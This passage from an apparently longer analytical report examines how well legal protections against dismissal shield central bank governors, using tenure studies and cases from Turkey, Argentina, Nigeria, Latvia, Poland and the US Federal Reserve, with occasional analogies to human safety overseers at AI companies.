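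Klomp and de Haan's finding concerns reforms of central bank independence in general, so the dismissal clause may not be why governors lasted longer. They may have stayed because their terms were longer, or because new limits on lending to the government had removed one of their main disputes with it.

In Rueda's data, who appointed the governor had no detectable effect on how long the governor stayed. A legal term of more than five years lowered the chance of departure by 7 to 19 percentage points a year, though the estimates were only just statistically significant by a lenient standard. At the average risk of 26 per cent a year, a governor can expect to last just under four years. Lowering that risk by 9 points, one of Rueda's middle estimates, would extend this to almost six years.

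Much of this effect could be arithmetic. Even if no government ever dismissed a governor, replacing four-year terms with eight-year ones would cut the yearly rate of departure from 25 to 12.5 per cent. This 12.5-point fall is well within Rueda's range, so the estimate does not show that a long term deters dismissal. The estimate also compares each country with itself over time, so it rests on the few that changed the length of the term, among them Argentina, Bolivia, Honduras and Venezuela in the 1990s. Those countries made many other changes in the same decade, which could also have affected how often governors left.

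Rueda calculated that 64 per cent of 75 governors with long legal terms left early, and 42 of the 75 had gone within four years. Some will have left by choice, but a government drafting a ten-year term for an overseer should not assume that the overseer will serve close to ten years. Rueda's model has no variable for the permitted grounds of dismissal, so it cannot show whether governors who can be removed only for cause stay in office longer than those who can be removed at will.

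### Politically motivated changes since 2000

The number of departures doesn't show why governors left. Bolhuis and colleagues used news reports from the time to try to determine the reasons for the 132 changes of governor in their data. They classified a change as politically motivated if either the departure or the new appointment was.

The three researchers first set aside changes of governor that followed the normal procedure and drew no reports of official displeasure with the old governor or political favour towards the new one. Each then independently read the coverage of the remaining cases. They excluded those they agreed resulted from a personal scandal and classed the rest as politically motivated.

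Argentina in 2015 was a clear case, because the new president had said publicly that the governor was not qualified and had nominated a replacement. India in 2016 was less clear. Raghuram Rajan left at the end of his three-year term, after weeks of public attacks, whereas recent governors had all received a two-year extension. Protection from removal would not have helped him, because his term had expired. The researchers did not count Switzerland in 2012, where the governor resigned over a family member's currency purchase and the deputy took over.

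The scandal rule may lead to some undercounting. A government that wants a governor gone can look for a scandal, or encourage one, and if it succeeds, the governor's departure may look personal. Overcounting is also possible, because any governor whose term ends during a dispute over interest rates is likely to attract press reports of friction.

| Group | Changes of governor | Politically motivated | Share |
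|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 central banks | 132 | 50 | 38% |
| Emerging markets (17) | 93 | 45 | 48% |
| Advanced economies (11) | 39 | 5 | 13% |

Politically motivated changes of governor were also concentrated in a few places. Eleven of the 28 central banks had none, while in four emerging markets they made up at least three-quarters of all changes.

Governors who left in a politically motivated transition had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others. Some of this gap results from the method rather than from political interference. Leaving before the end of the term was one of the triggers for closer scrutiny of a case, so the political group was bound to contain more short tenures. It is more informative to compare governors within that group. Those with conventional views lasted 3.6 years and those with unconventional views 3.2, which suggests that conventional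 views gave governors little protection.

Half of the successors had belonged to a political party at some point, compared with 18 per cent of governors who arrived in routine changes, and 30 per cent were still members when they took office, compared with 4 per cent. Only 30 per cent came from inside the central bank, compared with 52 per cent after routine changes.

Bolhuis and colleagues estimated the economic effects by tracking each country for two years after it announced a new governor and comparing it with countries that had no change around that time. They excluded periods of war, fixed exchange rates or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund. After politically motivated changes, short-term interest rates fell, even after subtracting expected inflation. Inflation rose by a statistically significant amount over the first year, though the margin of error was wide. Economic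 growth also picked up, while forecasts for the government's budget balance barely moved, so extra public spending probably wasn't the reason. Routine changes of governor had no notable effect on interest rates.

Under orthodox governors, the rise in inflation was too small to distinguish from zero. However, the researchers classified governors using press coverage of their whole terms, so some may have been labelled unorthodox because they let inflation rise. That would exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

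Professional forecasters also expected politically appointed governors to resist inflation less. For each extra percentage point of expected inflation, they predicted that an ordinary governor would set interest rates nearly three-quarters of a point higher, but a politically appointed one only about half a point higher. When inflation came in a point above forecast, they raised their inflation forecasts for the following year by 0.79 points under politically appointed governors and by 0.36 under others. A government that changes the governor therefore quickly gets cheaper borrowing and faster growth, but forecasts of long-term growth did not improve, and doubts about inflation may outlast the faster growth.

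### Do the reform results and the country comparison conflict?

Bolhuis and colleagues then found almost no relationship between a country's average CBIE score since 2000 and the share of its transitions that were politically motivated. This appears to contradict Klomp and de Haan, because if reforms protect governors, countries with stronger laws should have fewer political changes.

Comparisons between countries can understate the effect of legal protection, because the countries that need strong laws may be the ones that pass them. Suppose a country's government interferes constantly, and its central bank governor has a 30 per cent chance of losing the job each year. The country passes a strict law, which raises its index score to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20 per cent. A neighbour scores only 0.5, but its government has long left the central bank alone, so the risk there is 10 per cent.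 The country with the stronger law loses governors twice as often, even though the law cut its own risk by a third. A comparison of national averages would miss that improvement, but a study of what happens when a country changes its law could detect it.

The two studies also measure different outcomes. Klomp and de Haan looked at how likely a governor is to be replaced, whereas Bolhuis and colleagues calculated what share of changes were political. Suppose a country had eight changes of governor in the 20 years before a reform, four of them political, and four in the 20 years after, two of them political. The number of political changes has halved, but their share is still 50 per cent. If a country had only one change of governor in the whole period, the share can only be zero or 100 per cent.

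Their definition of a political change includes appointing an ally to a vacant post, which rules against dismissal cannot prevent. Governments may appoint allies more often once dismissal becomes difficult. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, found that appointments became more political, particularly after reforms meant to protect central banks. So the same reform could keep sitting governors in office longer and make their successors more partisan.

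Finally, even a switch to for-cause removal that prevented every political dismissal would barely show up in this comparison, because the CBIE index gives the dismissal clause so little weight. The switch would raise a country's score by about 0.01, while countries' average scores range from roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

The results are compatible, and the reform study bears more directly on whether a country can make its governors safer from removal by changing the law. The country comparison is still a reason to worry about relying on a statute alone, because it means the overall strength of a central bank's law is a poor guide to how much politics will determine who runs the bank.

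A better test of the dismissal clause would compare early departures before and after a country moved from at-will to for-cause removal without changing the length of the governor's term. Garriga's dataset scores the clause separately, so a researcher could identify these countries, though there may not be many. The count of departures would have to exclude deaths and voluntary moves, and include resignations under pressure.

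## What happened when governments outside the United States dismissed central bank governors?

Individual cases are more useful than figures on how long governors last for understanding what a legal protection does once someone powerful wants a governor gone. Between 2010 and 2021, presidents in Turkey, Argentina and Nigeria forced out five central bank governors, and Latvia's anti-corruption office barred a sixth from work. Courts put two of the six back in office. Only one of them, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs of Latvia, then served out his term, and Latvian courts later convicted him of taking bribes.

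### Turkey: the protection went first

Until 2018, Turkey's central bank law gave the governor a five-year term. The government could end it early only if the governor broke the bank's rules on outside interests or became unable to do the job, a provision that would score 0.83 on the dismissal scale. In July 2018, as the country switched from a parliamentary to a presidential system, the outgoing cabinet issued Decree-Law 703 to adapt existing laws. Among many other changes, the decree deleted the five-year term from the central bank law and gave the president the power to appoint the governor. New rules on senior officials let the president dismiss them before their terms ended.

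President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used the new power a year later. The governor, Murat Çetinkaya, had kept the main interest rate at 24 per cent since a currency crisis in 2018. Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, wanted it lower. On 6 July 2019, he issued a decree replacing Çetinkaya with a deputy, Murat Uysal. Erdoğan gave no reason in the decree, but said afterwards that Çetinkaya had ignored repeated requests to cut rates. Less than three weeks after the dismissal, the bank cut the rate by 4.25 percentage points.

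Uysal kept cutting the interest rate, to 8.25 per cent by May 2020, but still lost his job that November after the lira fell steeply. The next governor, Naci Ağbal, a former finance minister, raised the rate from 10.25 to 19 per cent in three steps. Erdoğan dismissed him two days after the last increase. By Ioannidou and colleagues' dates, Uysal lasted 16 months and Ağbal just over four. Ağbal's successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, was a former member of parliament for the ruling party who had criticised high rates in a newspaper column. Starting in September 2021, he cut the rate to 14 per cent in four months. Annual inflation passed 80 per cent the following year, though energy prices also contributed.

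None of the three governors returned to office. Critics, including a former governor, argued in 2019 that the bank's own law still restricted the grounds for dismissal, but no court ruled on this in time to help Çetinkaya. In June 2024, Turkey's Constitutional Court published a ruling that struck down parts of the 2018 decree, including its changes to the governor's position, because such matters required an ordinary statute. It gave parliament a year to pass one. The ruling came almost five years after the first dismissal, and it concerned the use of a decree rather than the power itself, so parliament could restore the president's power by passing a law.

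A safety overseer protected by a company policy would be in a similar position if the chief executive could rewrite the policy. Even a clause in the company's charter gives little security if insiders control enough votes to amend it.

### Argentina: a judge ruled within a day

Martín Redrado's case is the most similar of these to a safety overseer refusing to approve a release, because he was holding up a specific action the government wanted. In December 2009, Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, issued an emergency decree ordering the central bank to put about $6.6 billion of its reserves into a fund for paying government debt. Redrado, the bank's president, delayed the transfer. He argued that it needed legal review and that creditors suing Argentina in New York might be able to seize the money.

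Argentina's central bank charter allowed the president to remove the bank's governor for misconduct or breach of duty, but only after hearing a congressional committee's advice. When the governor, Martín Redrado, refused to resign, President Cristina Fernández dismissed him by decree on 7 January 2010, citing misconduct. Congress was in its summer recess, and she did not consult the committee. The bank's vice-president, Miguel Ángel Pesce, took charge.

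The next day, a federal judge, María José Sarmiento, suspended the dismissal and, in a separate order, froze the transfer of reserves. Redrado returned to work for about two weeks. The government appealed and convened the committee. On 22 January an appeals court issued a ruling that the government treated as ending his reinstatement. Pesce took charge again, and police stopped Redrado from entering the building. He announced his resignation on 29 January. The committee, whose advice the president was free to ignore, recommended his removal a few days later.

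Fernández then appointed Mercedes Marcó del Pont, who supported using the reserves. On 1 March, the government replaced the frozen decree with new ones, and the bank transferred the money the same day, eleven weeks after the original decree. The freeze had lasted for a month after Redrado left, so it had not depended on his keeping the job. But once the government had a willing successor, it needed only a differently worded decree to get the money.

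Restricting dismissal to misconduct did not keep the policy dispute out of the case either. Fernández's supporters argued that an emergency decree had the force of law and that an unelected official who failed to carry it out was breaching his duty. Redrado's supporters believed he was defending the reserves against a decree of doubtful legality. A for-cause rule gives an overseer little protection in the situation it is meant for if an insider may order the overseer to approve something and then treat refusal as misconduct.

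### Nigeria: suspension in place of removal

On paper, Nigeria's governor was harder to remove than any of the others. The Central Bank of Nigeria Act of 2007 allowed the president to remove the governor only with the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

Lamido Sanusi, governor of Nigeria's central bank since 2009, told senators that the state oil company had failed to hand over about $20 billion in oil revenue. On 20 February 2014, President Goodluck Jonathan suspended him without asking the Senate to vote. The government accused Sanusi of misconduct and reckless spending at the bank, relying on a report by the national accounting regulator.

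The Act had no procedure for suspending a governor. Jonathan argued that the president could suspend an official he could appoint, and that the Senate had no role because Sanusi was still formally the governor. Sanusi's side replied that a president who needs the Senate's consent to remove a governor cannot get the same result alone by calling it a suspension. Their argument seems much stronger when the suspension is open-ended, because it can then outlast the governor's term. Sanusi's term expired at the beginning of June, so a suspension of fifteen weeks was enough to prevent him from returning to office.

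A deputy governor, Sarah Alade, ran the bank in the meantime. Jonathan nominated a permanent successor, Godwin Emefiele, on the day of the suspension. Sanusi's term was nearly over, so the government would have needed a nominee soon anyway, but the timing suggests that Jonathan did not expect him to return.

Sanusi sued, but after three months, on 20 May, the Federal High Court decided that it had no jurisdiction because it regarded the case as an employment dispute for a different court. His term ended two weeks later without a ruling on whether the suspension was lawful. A later president, Bola Tinubu, suspended Emefiele in the same way in June 2023, and Emefiele did not return to office either.

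Companies commonly do something similar when they put an employee on paid leave during an investigation. A safety lead on leave keeps the title and salary but can't see test results or refuse a release. If the lead's contract restricts only dismissal, the company may not have breached it. The Nigerian court's reason for declining the case could also apply to company overseers, since most judges are likely to see their claims as employment disputes.

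### Latvia: a court the government did not control

Latvia also kept its governor out of office without formally dismissing him, but there a court reviewed and reversed the decision. The case began with a criminal allegation rather than a known quarrel over policy. In February 2018, Latvia's Anti-Corruption Office arrested the governor, Rimšēvičs, on suspicion of seeking and accepting a bribe in 2013 to use his influence for a private bank, Trasta Komercbanka. The Baltic Times' *European Court of Justice annuls decision suspending Bank of Latvia president Rimsevics* described the alleged bribes as €250,000 and a trip to Russia. Rimšēvičs denied all the allegations.

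The office released him on 19 February but barred him from acting as governor, required a surety and forbade him to leave Latvia without permission. Because Latvia uses the euro, its governor also sits on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the whole euro area and usually meets in Frankfurt. The travel restriction alone would have let Latvian officials decide whether he could attend meetings there.

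Under Latvian law, parliament appoints and dismisses the governor, and a dismissed governor can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Parliament had not dismissed Rimšēvičs, so he could not appeal there. He asked a court in Riga to lift the work ban and the travel restriction, and it refused within four days.

He then relied directly on Article 14.2 of the Statute of the European System of Central Banks, which allows dismissal only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for the job. The article also guarantees national governors a term of at least five years and gives them two months to challenge a removal at the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The Statute is part of the EU treaties, so no single country can amend it the way Turkey amended its central bank law.

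This is an unusual power. Smits (2020), in *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*, explains that someone who believes a national decision breaks EU law normally has to sue in a national court, which can refer questions to the European Court of Justice. Under Article 14.2, the case goes directly to that court. The article had been in the treaties since 1993, but the Latvian case produced the first judgment on it.

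The ECB's Governing Council can also sue, so the protection does not depend on whether the governor is willing to fight the authority that appointed him, as Smits pointed out in 1997. The institution still has an interest in the post even if the governor gives up. In this case both sued, Rimšēvičs on 16 March 2018 and the ECB about three weeks later.

For the first five months, nobody could cast Latvia's vote at the ECB. On 20 July, the Court's vice-president ordered Latvia to let Rimšēvičs appoint an alternate, reasoning that the long absence of a voting member could do the ECB serious and irreparable damage. This restored Latvia's vote, though the governor himself remained barred. Meanwhile, the deputy governor, whose position had the same legal guarantees as the governor's, ran the Bank of Latvia.

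### Why the Court annulled the ban

Latvia's main defence was similar to Nigeria's. It argued that Article 14.2 covered only a governor's permanent removal, which only parliament could carry out, and that the action against the governor was a temporary step to protect an investigation. It added that the bank was as independent as before because a deputy with the same guarantees had taken over.

The Court disagreed. It reasoned that even a temporary ban could put pressure on a governor, especially as Latvia had indicated that it might lift the ban depending on how Rimšēvičs behaved. If temporary measures were exempt from review, a government could avoid it by imposing one after another. Latvian law allowed this ban to last up to 22 months, until December 2019, the month his term ended. The Court therefore treated the ban as relief from office based on its effect, regardless of how Latvian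 law classified it.

The harder problem was how much proof to require. The ECB argued that Latvia needed a conviction before suspending its governor, unless there were exceptional circumstances, such as established or undisputed evidence. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general, who gives the judges a non-binding opinion before they rule, would have accepted either a judgment on the merits or specific tangible evidence, according to Agence Europe's *Latvia has not revealed actual facts leading to suspension of governor*. The Court asked for "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct. It accepted that a country might need to suspend a governor during a criminal investigation, particularly to stop the governor from obstructing it.

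Latvia did not meet even that standard. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019), records that Latvia supplied no prima facie evidence of bribery in its written case. Latvia had at first claimed that its criminal procedure code kept the investigation confidential. When the Court's president asked for the supporting documents at the hearing, Latvia handed over 44, but none gave the judges grounds to think the accusations were well founded. Late in the proceedings, Latvia offered further evidence without specifying what it was, and the Court declined the offer.

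Kokott thought the Court could only declare that Latvia had broken the rules, which would have left Latvia to lift the ban. Even the ECB had asked only for a declaration. On 26 February 2019, however, the judges annulled the ban themselves. They reasoned that a declaration would have made the governor's return depend on enforcement by national authorities, the bodies that Article 14.2 was meant to guard against. They annulled only the ban on acting as governor and did not interfere with the criminal investigation.

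According to Smits, Rimšēvičs then voted at the ECB again until near the end of his term, when its rotation system left him without a vote. The judgment came a year after the ban and left him about ten months in office. If he had been as close to the end of his term as Sanusi was when he was banned, the judgment would have come about nine months after his term ended. An AI company could release several models in the year the Court took, so a similar appeal would help an overseer only if an interim order could halt the release in the meantime.

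### The governor was later found guilty

In December 2023, a Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery. It sentenced him to six years in prison, banned him from public office for five years, and confiscated about €25,000 and several properties, according to Central Banking's *Latvian ex-governor Rimšēvičs sentenced to six years in prison*. An appeal court upheld the verdict on 1 September 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026). Rimšēvičs still denies the charges. In his final statement, he said nobody had proved when, where, how or for what the bribes were paid, LA.LV's *Apgabaltiesa negroza pirmās instances spriedumu bijušā Latvijas Bankas prezidenta Rimšēviča* reports.

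Because of Article 14.2, a man who two courts found had taken bribes returned to run a central bank for ten months. Anyone who cites the case as a success for independence should acknowledge that drawback. The Court may still have been right in 2019, because it had to decide on the evidence Latvia presented, and its judgment did not find him innocent. Investigators may have gathered the decisive evidence later, or they may have already had it and chosen not to reveal it. If they withheld it, the rule worked badly mainly because Latvia preferred losing the case to disclosing the evidence.

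A stricter rule that allowed suspension only after a conviction would have had its own problems. Almost five years and ten months passed between the ban and the first conviction. Under such a rule, a corrupt governor could have completed an entire five-year term, the minimum under Article 14.2, before anyone could act, and the misconduct clause would have been useless for most purposes.

Suspension on accusation alone is too easy to exploit. Smits notes that the accusations came from the owners of Trasta Komercbanka, whose licence the ECB had withdrawn. Their accusations may have been true, but people whom an official regulates often have a motive to make false ones, as would an AI company in dispute with an evaluator. The Court's standard is a compromise that lets a government suspend a governor quickly if it can soon show evidence to a judge it does not control.

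### What separates the cases?

| Case | Rule at the time | Action | Review | Who ran the bank | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 2019–2021 | President could dismiss early | Three dismissals by decree | Constitutional ruling in 2024 | New governor at once | None |
| Argentina, 2010 | Misconduct or breach of duty, after advice from Congress | Dismissal without the advice | Judge, after 1 day | Bank's vice-president | About two weeks |
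| Nigeria, 2014 | Two-thirds of Senate must agree | Suspension | Court declined the case after 3 months | Deputy governor | None |
| Latvia, 2018 | Serious misconduct or no longer qualified | Temporary ban | Court of Justice, after 12 months | Deputy governor | Remaining ten months |

Limits on the grounds for dismissal do not distinguish the successful case from the others. Argentina and Latvia both had such limits, and Redrado still lost his job within a month. Requiring a vote in the legislature does not distinguish it either, since Nigeria had the most demanding requirement and Jonathan never held the vote. The speed of a court ruling matters only in relation to the time left in the governor's term. Argentina's judge ruled far faster than the Court of Justice, but the government found another way to remove Redrado.

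The best safeguard seems to be a reviewer outside the government's control that can cancel the measure against a governor, whatever the government calls it, before the governor's term ends. Only Rimšēvičs fully had this protection. A judge acted in time to help Redrado, but the government could still appoint his replacement and issue new decrees, and the only other body it had to consult could only give advice. The court hearing Sanusi's case never ruled on its merits.

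Four cases chosen for their prominence cannot establish that this feature caused the difference, and Latvia was unusual in other ways too. Its government had little to gain by defying the Court, because the ECB sets interest rates for the whole euro area and a compliant Latvian governor would have had one vote among many. Defying the Court would also have meant a confrontation with the EU and the ECB. Erdoğan and Fernández, by contrast, could get what they wanted within weeks of changing the governor, so a court in Luxembourg might have found them much harder to restrain.

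The selection of cases also leaves out successes. If a protection is so strong that a president never tries to dismiss the governor, there is no case to study. Governors who left without protest are missing too. A fair test would start from a complete list of changes of governor, such as the one Bolhuis and colleagues compiled for 28 central banks, and record for each contested departure how much of the term remained and who could overturn the decision.

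### Poland could provide a harder test

Two newer disputes remained unresolved in late 2026. In one, President Trump was trying to dismiss Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, who declined to attend a White House hearing in November (Koroes, 2026, *Lisa Cook declines to attend ‘unfair’ White House hearing*). The other was in Poland, where Article 14.2 applies although the country has kept its own currency.

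In March 2024, members of Poland's governing coalition began trying to send the central bank's governor, Adam Glapiński, to the State Tribunal, a special court for senior officials. They accused him of, among other things, illegally financing the previous government through bond purchases and misleading the finance ministry about the bank's profits. He denies wrongdoing. Under the law on the tribunal, a vote by the lower house to bring charges would suspend him before any verdict. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had ruled against such a suspension in January 2024, but the government disputes that tribunal's legitimacy.

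A former head of the bank has since questioned Glapiński's political neutrality, and a referral was still only a possibility in October 2026 (Thiffault, 2026, *Former NBP chief questions Glapiński's political neutrality*). A referral could leave the bank without a leader. The coalition could not freely install an ally, because President Karol Nawrocki, who opposes the government, nominates the governor and the lower house must approve the choice.

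If the lower house votes to charge him, Glapiński could ask the Court of Justice to treat his suspension as relief from office, as it did for Rimšēvičs. The judges would then have to separate alleged misconduct from decisions about monetary policy, because the accusations mix the two. A judgment as slow as the Latvian one could take up most of his remaining term, which ends in June 2028.

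## How do governments influence a governor they cannot dismiss?

A government that wants lower interest rates has several options besides dismissing the governor. It can wait for the term to end and appoint an ally, pressure the governor in private or in public, start a criminal investigation, demand a resignation or change the law. Some of these options become more attractive when dismissal is difficult.

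If a reform takes one tool away from politicians but leaves their motives and power unchanged, they use another. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson, Querubín and Robinson, 2008) calls this the seesaw effect. A government that can no longer order the central bank to create money may borrow more instead, or choose a governor who will do what it wants without being told. In the paper's data, central bank reforms reduced inflation mainly in countries where politicians faced moderate constraints, because countries with strong constraints had less to fix and politicians under weak constraints could ignore the new law.

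### Choosing a loyal successor

Every governor's term ends eventually, and a president who takes office at a random point in a fixed five-year term waits two and a half years on average for the vacancy.

Ioannidou and colleagues tested whether governments use these vacancies to get around reforms. They studied 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020, and scored how independent of the government each new governor appeared at the time. They used biographies to check whether the governor had come straight from a government job, shared the ruling party's politics or had relatives in it, and newspaper reports to check whether the international press saw the choice as political. They also asked 587 academic economists about governors in their own countries, and 262 replied. The three sources count equally toward an index from 0 to 1, on which the average governor scored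 0.55.

About 45 per cent of the new governors shared the ruling party's politics, and 27 per cent had come directly from a government job. Neither proves that a governor will obey, and the index may misclassify some independent-minded people as loyalists. But the governors who scored higher when appointed were also the ones the economists later judged to have acted independently in office.

Central bank laws became much stronger over these 35 years, but appointments did not become more independent. The researchers compared each country with itself over time and estimated that moving from the bottom of the CBIE index to the top would raise the appointment score by only 0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For a realistic reform that adds 0.2 to the CBIE score, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.07 in the appointment score to a rise of about 0.09, so the data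 rule out a large improvement. They found much the same result when they looked only at the rules on governors and boards.

A crisis might lead a government both to reform the law and to choose a particular kind of governor, which would distort this comparison. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, an outside influence on the law that should not affect appointments directly. They predicted the legal independence of each country's central bank from the average in the rest of its region, because reforms tend to spread between neighbours. The estimate was −0.17, again not statistically different from zero. The researchers acknowledge that the method fails if a regional crisis affects both laws and appointments.

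Before a central bank gained control of monetary policy, legal protection for its governor and board had no clear relationship with the kind of person the government appointed. Afterwards, a rise of 0.10 in the protection score went with a fall of about 0.17 in the appointment score, nearly half a standard deviation. Governments had a reason to behave this way, because the choice of governor matters more when the bank sets interest rates, and a loyal governor with strong protection is hard for the next government to remove.

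The size of this effect is uncertain. When the researchers weighted the same evidence differently, the estimate shrank by about two-thirds and only just passed a lenient test of significance. Countries also tended to make several changes at once, so the result cannot be attributed to for-cause removal alone.

Outside pressure seems to have helped. Stronger laws did less harm to appointments, or none, while a country was negotiating to join the European Union, and results were similar during an International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme. Within the same country, governors appointed during an IMF programme scored 0.47 higher than those appointed at other times. Both organisations had something the government wanted, which may explain their influence, but it may also mean the influence fades once the country has joined or repaid its loans.

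Under governors who scored one standard deviation higher on independence, inflation was just under half a percentage point lower and the chance of a government debt crisis was 4 points lower. Ioannidou and colleagues warn that the appointments may not have caused these differences, because governments already facing high inflation or heavy debts may be more likely to appoint allies. Their evidence from financial markets is less exposed to this problem. Over the 11 days around the announcement of an appointment, government bonds returned 0.12 per cent more for each standard deviation by which the governor scored higher on independence.

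The governor's independence made little difference to inflation where the central bank had an explicit inflation target. A published target makes it easier to see when a governor loyal to the government is setting policy to suit it. An AI company's closest equivalent would be a published list of test results that rule out a release, since an overseer who gave in to the company and approved the release anyway would have to ignore the list openly.

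### Nixon and Burns

Appointing an ally as governor also makes later pressure more effective. Richard Nixon partly blamed his defeat in the 1960 election on rising unemployment, which he thought easier credit could have prevented. As president, he chose Arthur Burns, a friend and White House adviser, to chair the Federal Reserve from 1970. Just after announcing the choice, Nixon told Burns he was counting on him to prevent a recession, and joked about "the myth of the autonomous Fed".

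*How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (Abrams, 2006) transcribes White House recordings from the year before the 1972 election. Nixon spoke to Burns directly and had his budget director, George Shultz, keep pressing him to increase the money supply. They also reminded Burns that the president filled vacancies on the Fed's board. "I'm not going to let him name his people," Nixon told Shultz. Officials leaked a proposal to enlarge the board so that Nixon could appoint a majority of its new members, and planted a false story that Burns wanted a large pay rise, when he had suggested a pay cut.

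The Fed's main interest rate fell from 4.59 per cent in December 1971 to 3.43 per cent in February 1972. Nixon won re-election by a landslide that November. Price controls held inflation down to 3.6 per cent in 1972, but it reached 11.8 per cent in 1974, partly because of higher oil prices.

Burns's colleagues thought policy was too loose. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) reports that members of the rate-setting committee dissented 22 times between Burns's arrival and the election, 20 of them for tighter policy. After the election, 12 of 17 dissents were for easier policy.

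Burns may still have acted from conviction. He had argued since May 1970 that the government should restrain inflation with wage and price controls, although Nixon and his economic advisers opposed them at first. Once the controls were in place and unemployment was near 6 per cent, low interest rates could look like sensible policy. In his private diary, he described Nixon's demands with alarm, but Drechsel found no clear admission there that Burns had changed policy to satisfy them. Abrams suspects that the political connection mattered but accepts that it may be impossible to prove. The same problem would arise with a safety overseer who approved a risky model after several calls from the chief executive, because the overseer might have approved it anyway.

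### What did the pressure achieve?

Drechsel used presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to count more than 800 meetings and calls between presidents and Fed officials, 92 per cent of them with the chair. Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6.

A president may meet a governor only to get advice, so a meeting is not proof of pressure. Drechsel therefore uses a statistical model to identify episodes in which contacts increase, interest rates fall and prices rise, all by more than earlier economic conditions would predict. Drechsel also assumes that political pressure was the main cause of the jump in contacts in late 1971. The model then estimates what usually follows an episode of pressure.

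Ten extra contacts in a quarter were associated with an immediate one-percentage-point fall in interest rates, and with prices 4 per cent higher after several years. Nixon and Burns had 17 contacts in each of the last two quarters of 1971. Half that rate for six months would total 17 contacts, which is roughly how Drechsel estimates that prices would rise by about 7 per cent over a decade. There was little sign of any gain in output or employment.

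The method assumes part of its result, because it counts an episode as pressure only if prices rise at first. The findings that the rise lasts and that output does not grow are more informative, because the method does not assume them. The estimates also depend heavily on the Nixon case, though they were similar when Drechsel added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s.

Governments can also apply pressure in public. The Fed chair's calendars show only nine private contacts with Donald Trump during his first term, but he repeatedly threatened in public to dismiss the chair, Jerome Powell.

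### Public pressure in other countries

For *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Binder (2021) compiled data on 118 central banks from regular reports by two firms that analyse country risks. For each quarter, Binder recorded whether the reports described political pressure on each bank, and whether the bank was resisting or giving in. In an average year between 2010 and 2018, about 10 per cent of the banks were reported to be under pressure.

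An updated account, *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (Binder, 2024), found that 39 per cent of the central banks studied had faced political pressure at least once since 2010, nearly all of it for easier monetary policy. Leaders from nationalist parties were especially likely to apply pressure, and it was less common in countries with strong checks and balances.

On Binder's measure, legal independence had almost no relationship with how often a central bank came under pressure. Turkey's central bank had one of the highest scores for legal independence, around 0.9, and faced pressure in 60 per cent of quarters. The law may still help, because a minister who already controls the central bank has no reason to attack it in public, so countries with weak laws may look calmer than they are. The measure would also miss cases where a governor gives in after a private phone call.

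Inflation tended to rise after an episode of pressure even when the bank reportedly resisted. Binder suggests that the public starts to doubt whether the bank will keep resisting, so people expect higher inflation and set prices and wages accordingly. Another possibility is that politicians complain most when the bank is raising interest rates, which it does because inflation is already rising. Both explanations may be true, and the data do not distinguish between them.

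### Investigation and prosecution

A for-cause rule gives a government a reason to look for misconduct. In January 2026, four months before his term as Fed chair was due to end, Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas and threatened him with indictment. The department was examining his Senate testimony about renovating the Fed's buildings. Powell said the real reason for the threat was that the Fed had not set interest rates as President Trump wanted. The Fed left rates unchanged later that month.

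The department later closed the investigation. On 30 September, the Fed's inspector general reported no grounds for a criminal referral and no evidence of administrative misconduct over the project's excess costs, but found lax oversight. Two days later, the department said it would not reopen the case, according to Reuters' *DOJ will not reopen criminal probe into Fed's Powell, spokesperson says* (2026). By then Powell was no longer chair. Attorney General Todd Blanche did not rule out further scrutiny of the project.

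An investigation can influence an office-holder even if it never leads to charges, because it costs money, time and reputation. In the earlier example of an AI overseer, blocking a release was worth 1,000q − 20, where q is the chance of serious harm. Suppose the overseer cannot be dismissed but expects that blocking will bring an investigation with a personal cost of 30. The overseer then blocks only if

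1,000q − 20 > 30

The threshold rises from 2 to 5 per cent, although the chance of dismissal is zero.

The target may also be a relative of the governor. In Greece, prosecutors charged the wife of the central bank's governor, Yannis Stournaras, and a court acquitted her after many years. Ioannidou and colleagues report that many people saw the case as an attempt to make him resign. Stournaras had been finance minister shortly before he became governor in 2014, so close ties to one government did not protect him later.

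Immunity from prosecution would stop such tactics but would also protect governors who take bribes, as two Latvian courts found Rimšēvičs had done. The inspector general's criticism of the Fed's oversight also shows that an investigation can have a political motive and still find a real problem.

### Forcing a resignation

A resignation ends a governor's term without the government having to prove anything. A Fed chair resigned in 1951 after a dispute that also shows the value of a protected seat on the board.

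During and after the Second World War, the Fed held interest rates down so that the government could borrow cheaply. Marriner Eccles, its chair, had irritated the Treasury, and in 1948 President Harry Truman declined to reappoint him as chair, without giving a reason. Thomas McCabe, a businessman, replaced him. But Eccles's separate term as a board member ran until 1958, and he stayed on the board, as Hetzel and Leach recount in *The Fiftieth Anniversary of the Treasury-Fed Accord*.

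By January 1951, the Korean War was pushing up inflation and the Fed wanted to stop holding rates down. Truman called the whole rate-setting committee to the White House, which then announced that the committee had agreed to keep rates down. The committee had made no such promise, and Eccles gave two newspapers a memorandum that said so. In February, the Fed told the Treasury that it would no longer hold rates down. On 4 March, the two sides announced an agreement, known as the Treasury-Fed Accord.

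The White House then forced McCabe to resign, according to Federal Reserve History's *From WWII to the Treasury-Fed Accord*. He left at the end of the month. The law already allowed the president to remove a board member only for cause, but this rule protects only members who refuse to resign, because a court usually has no dismissal to review after a resignation.

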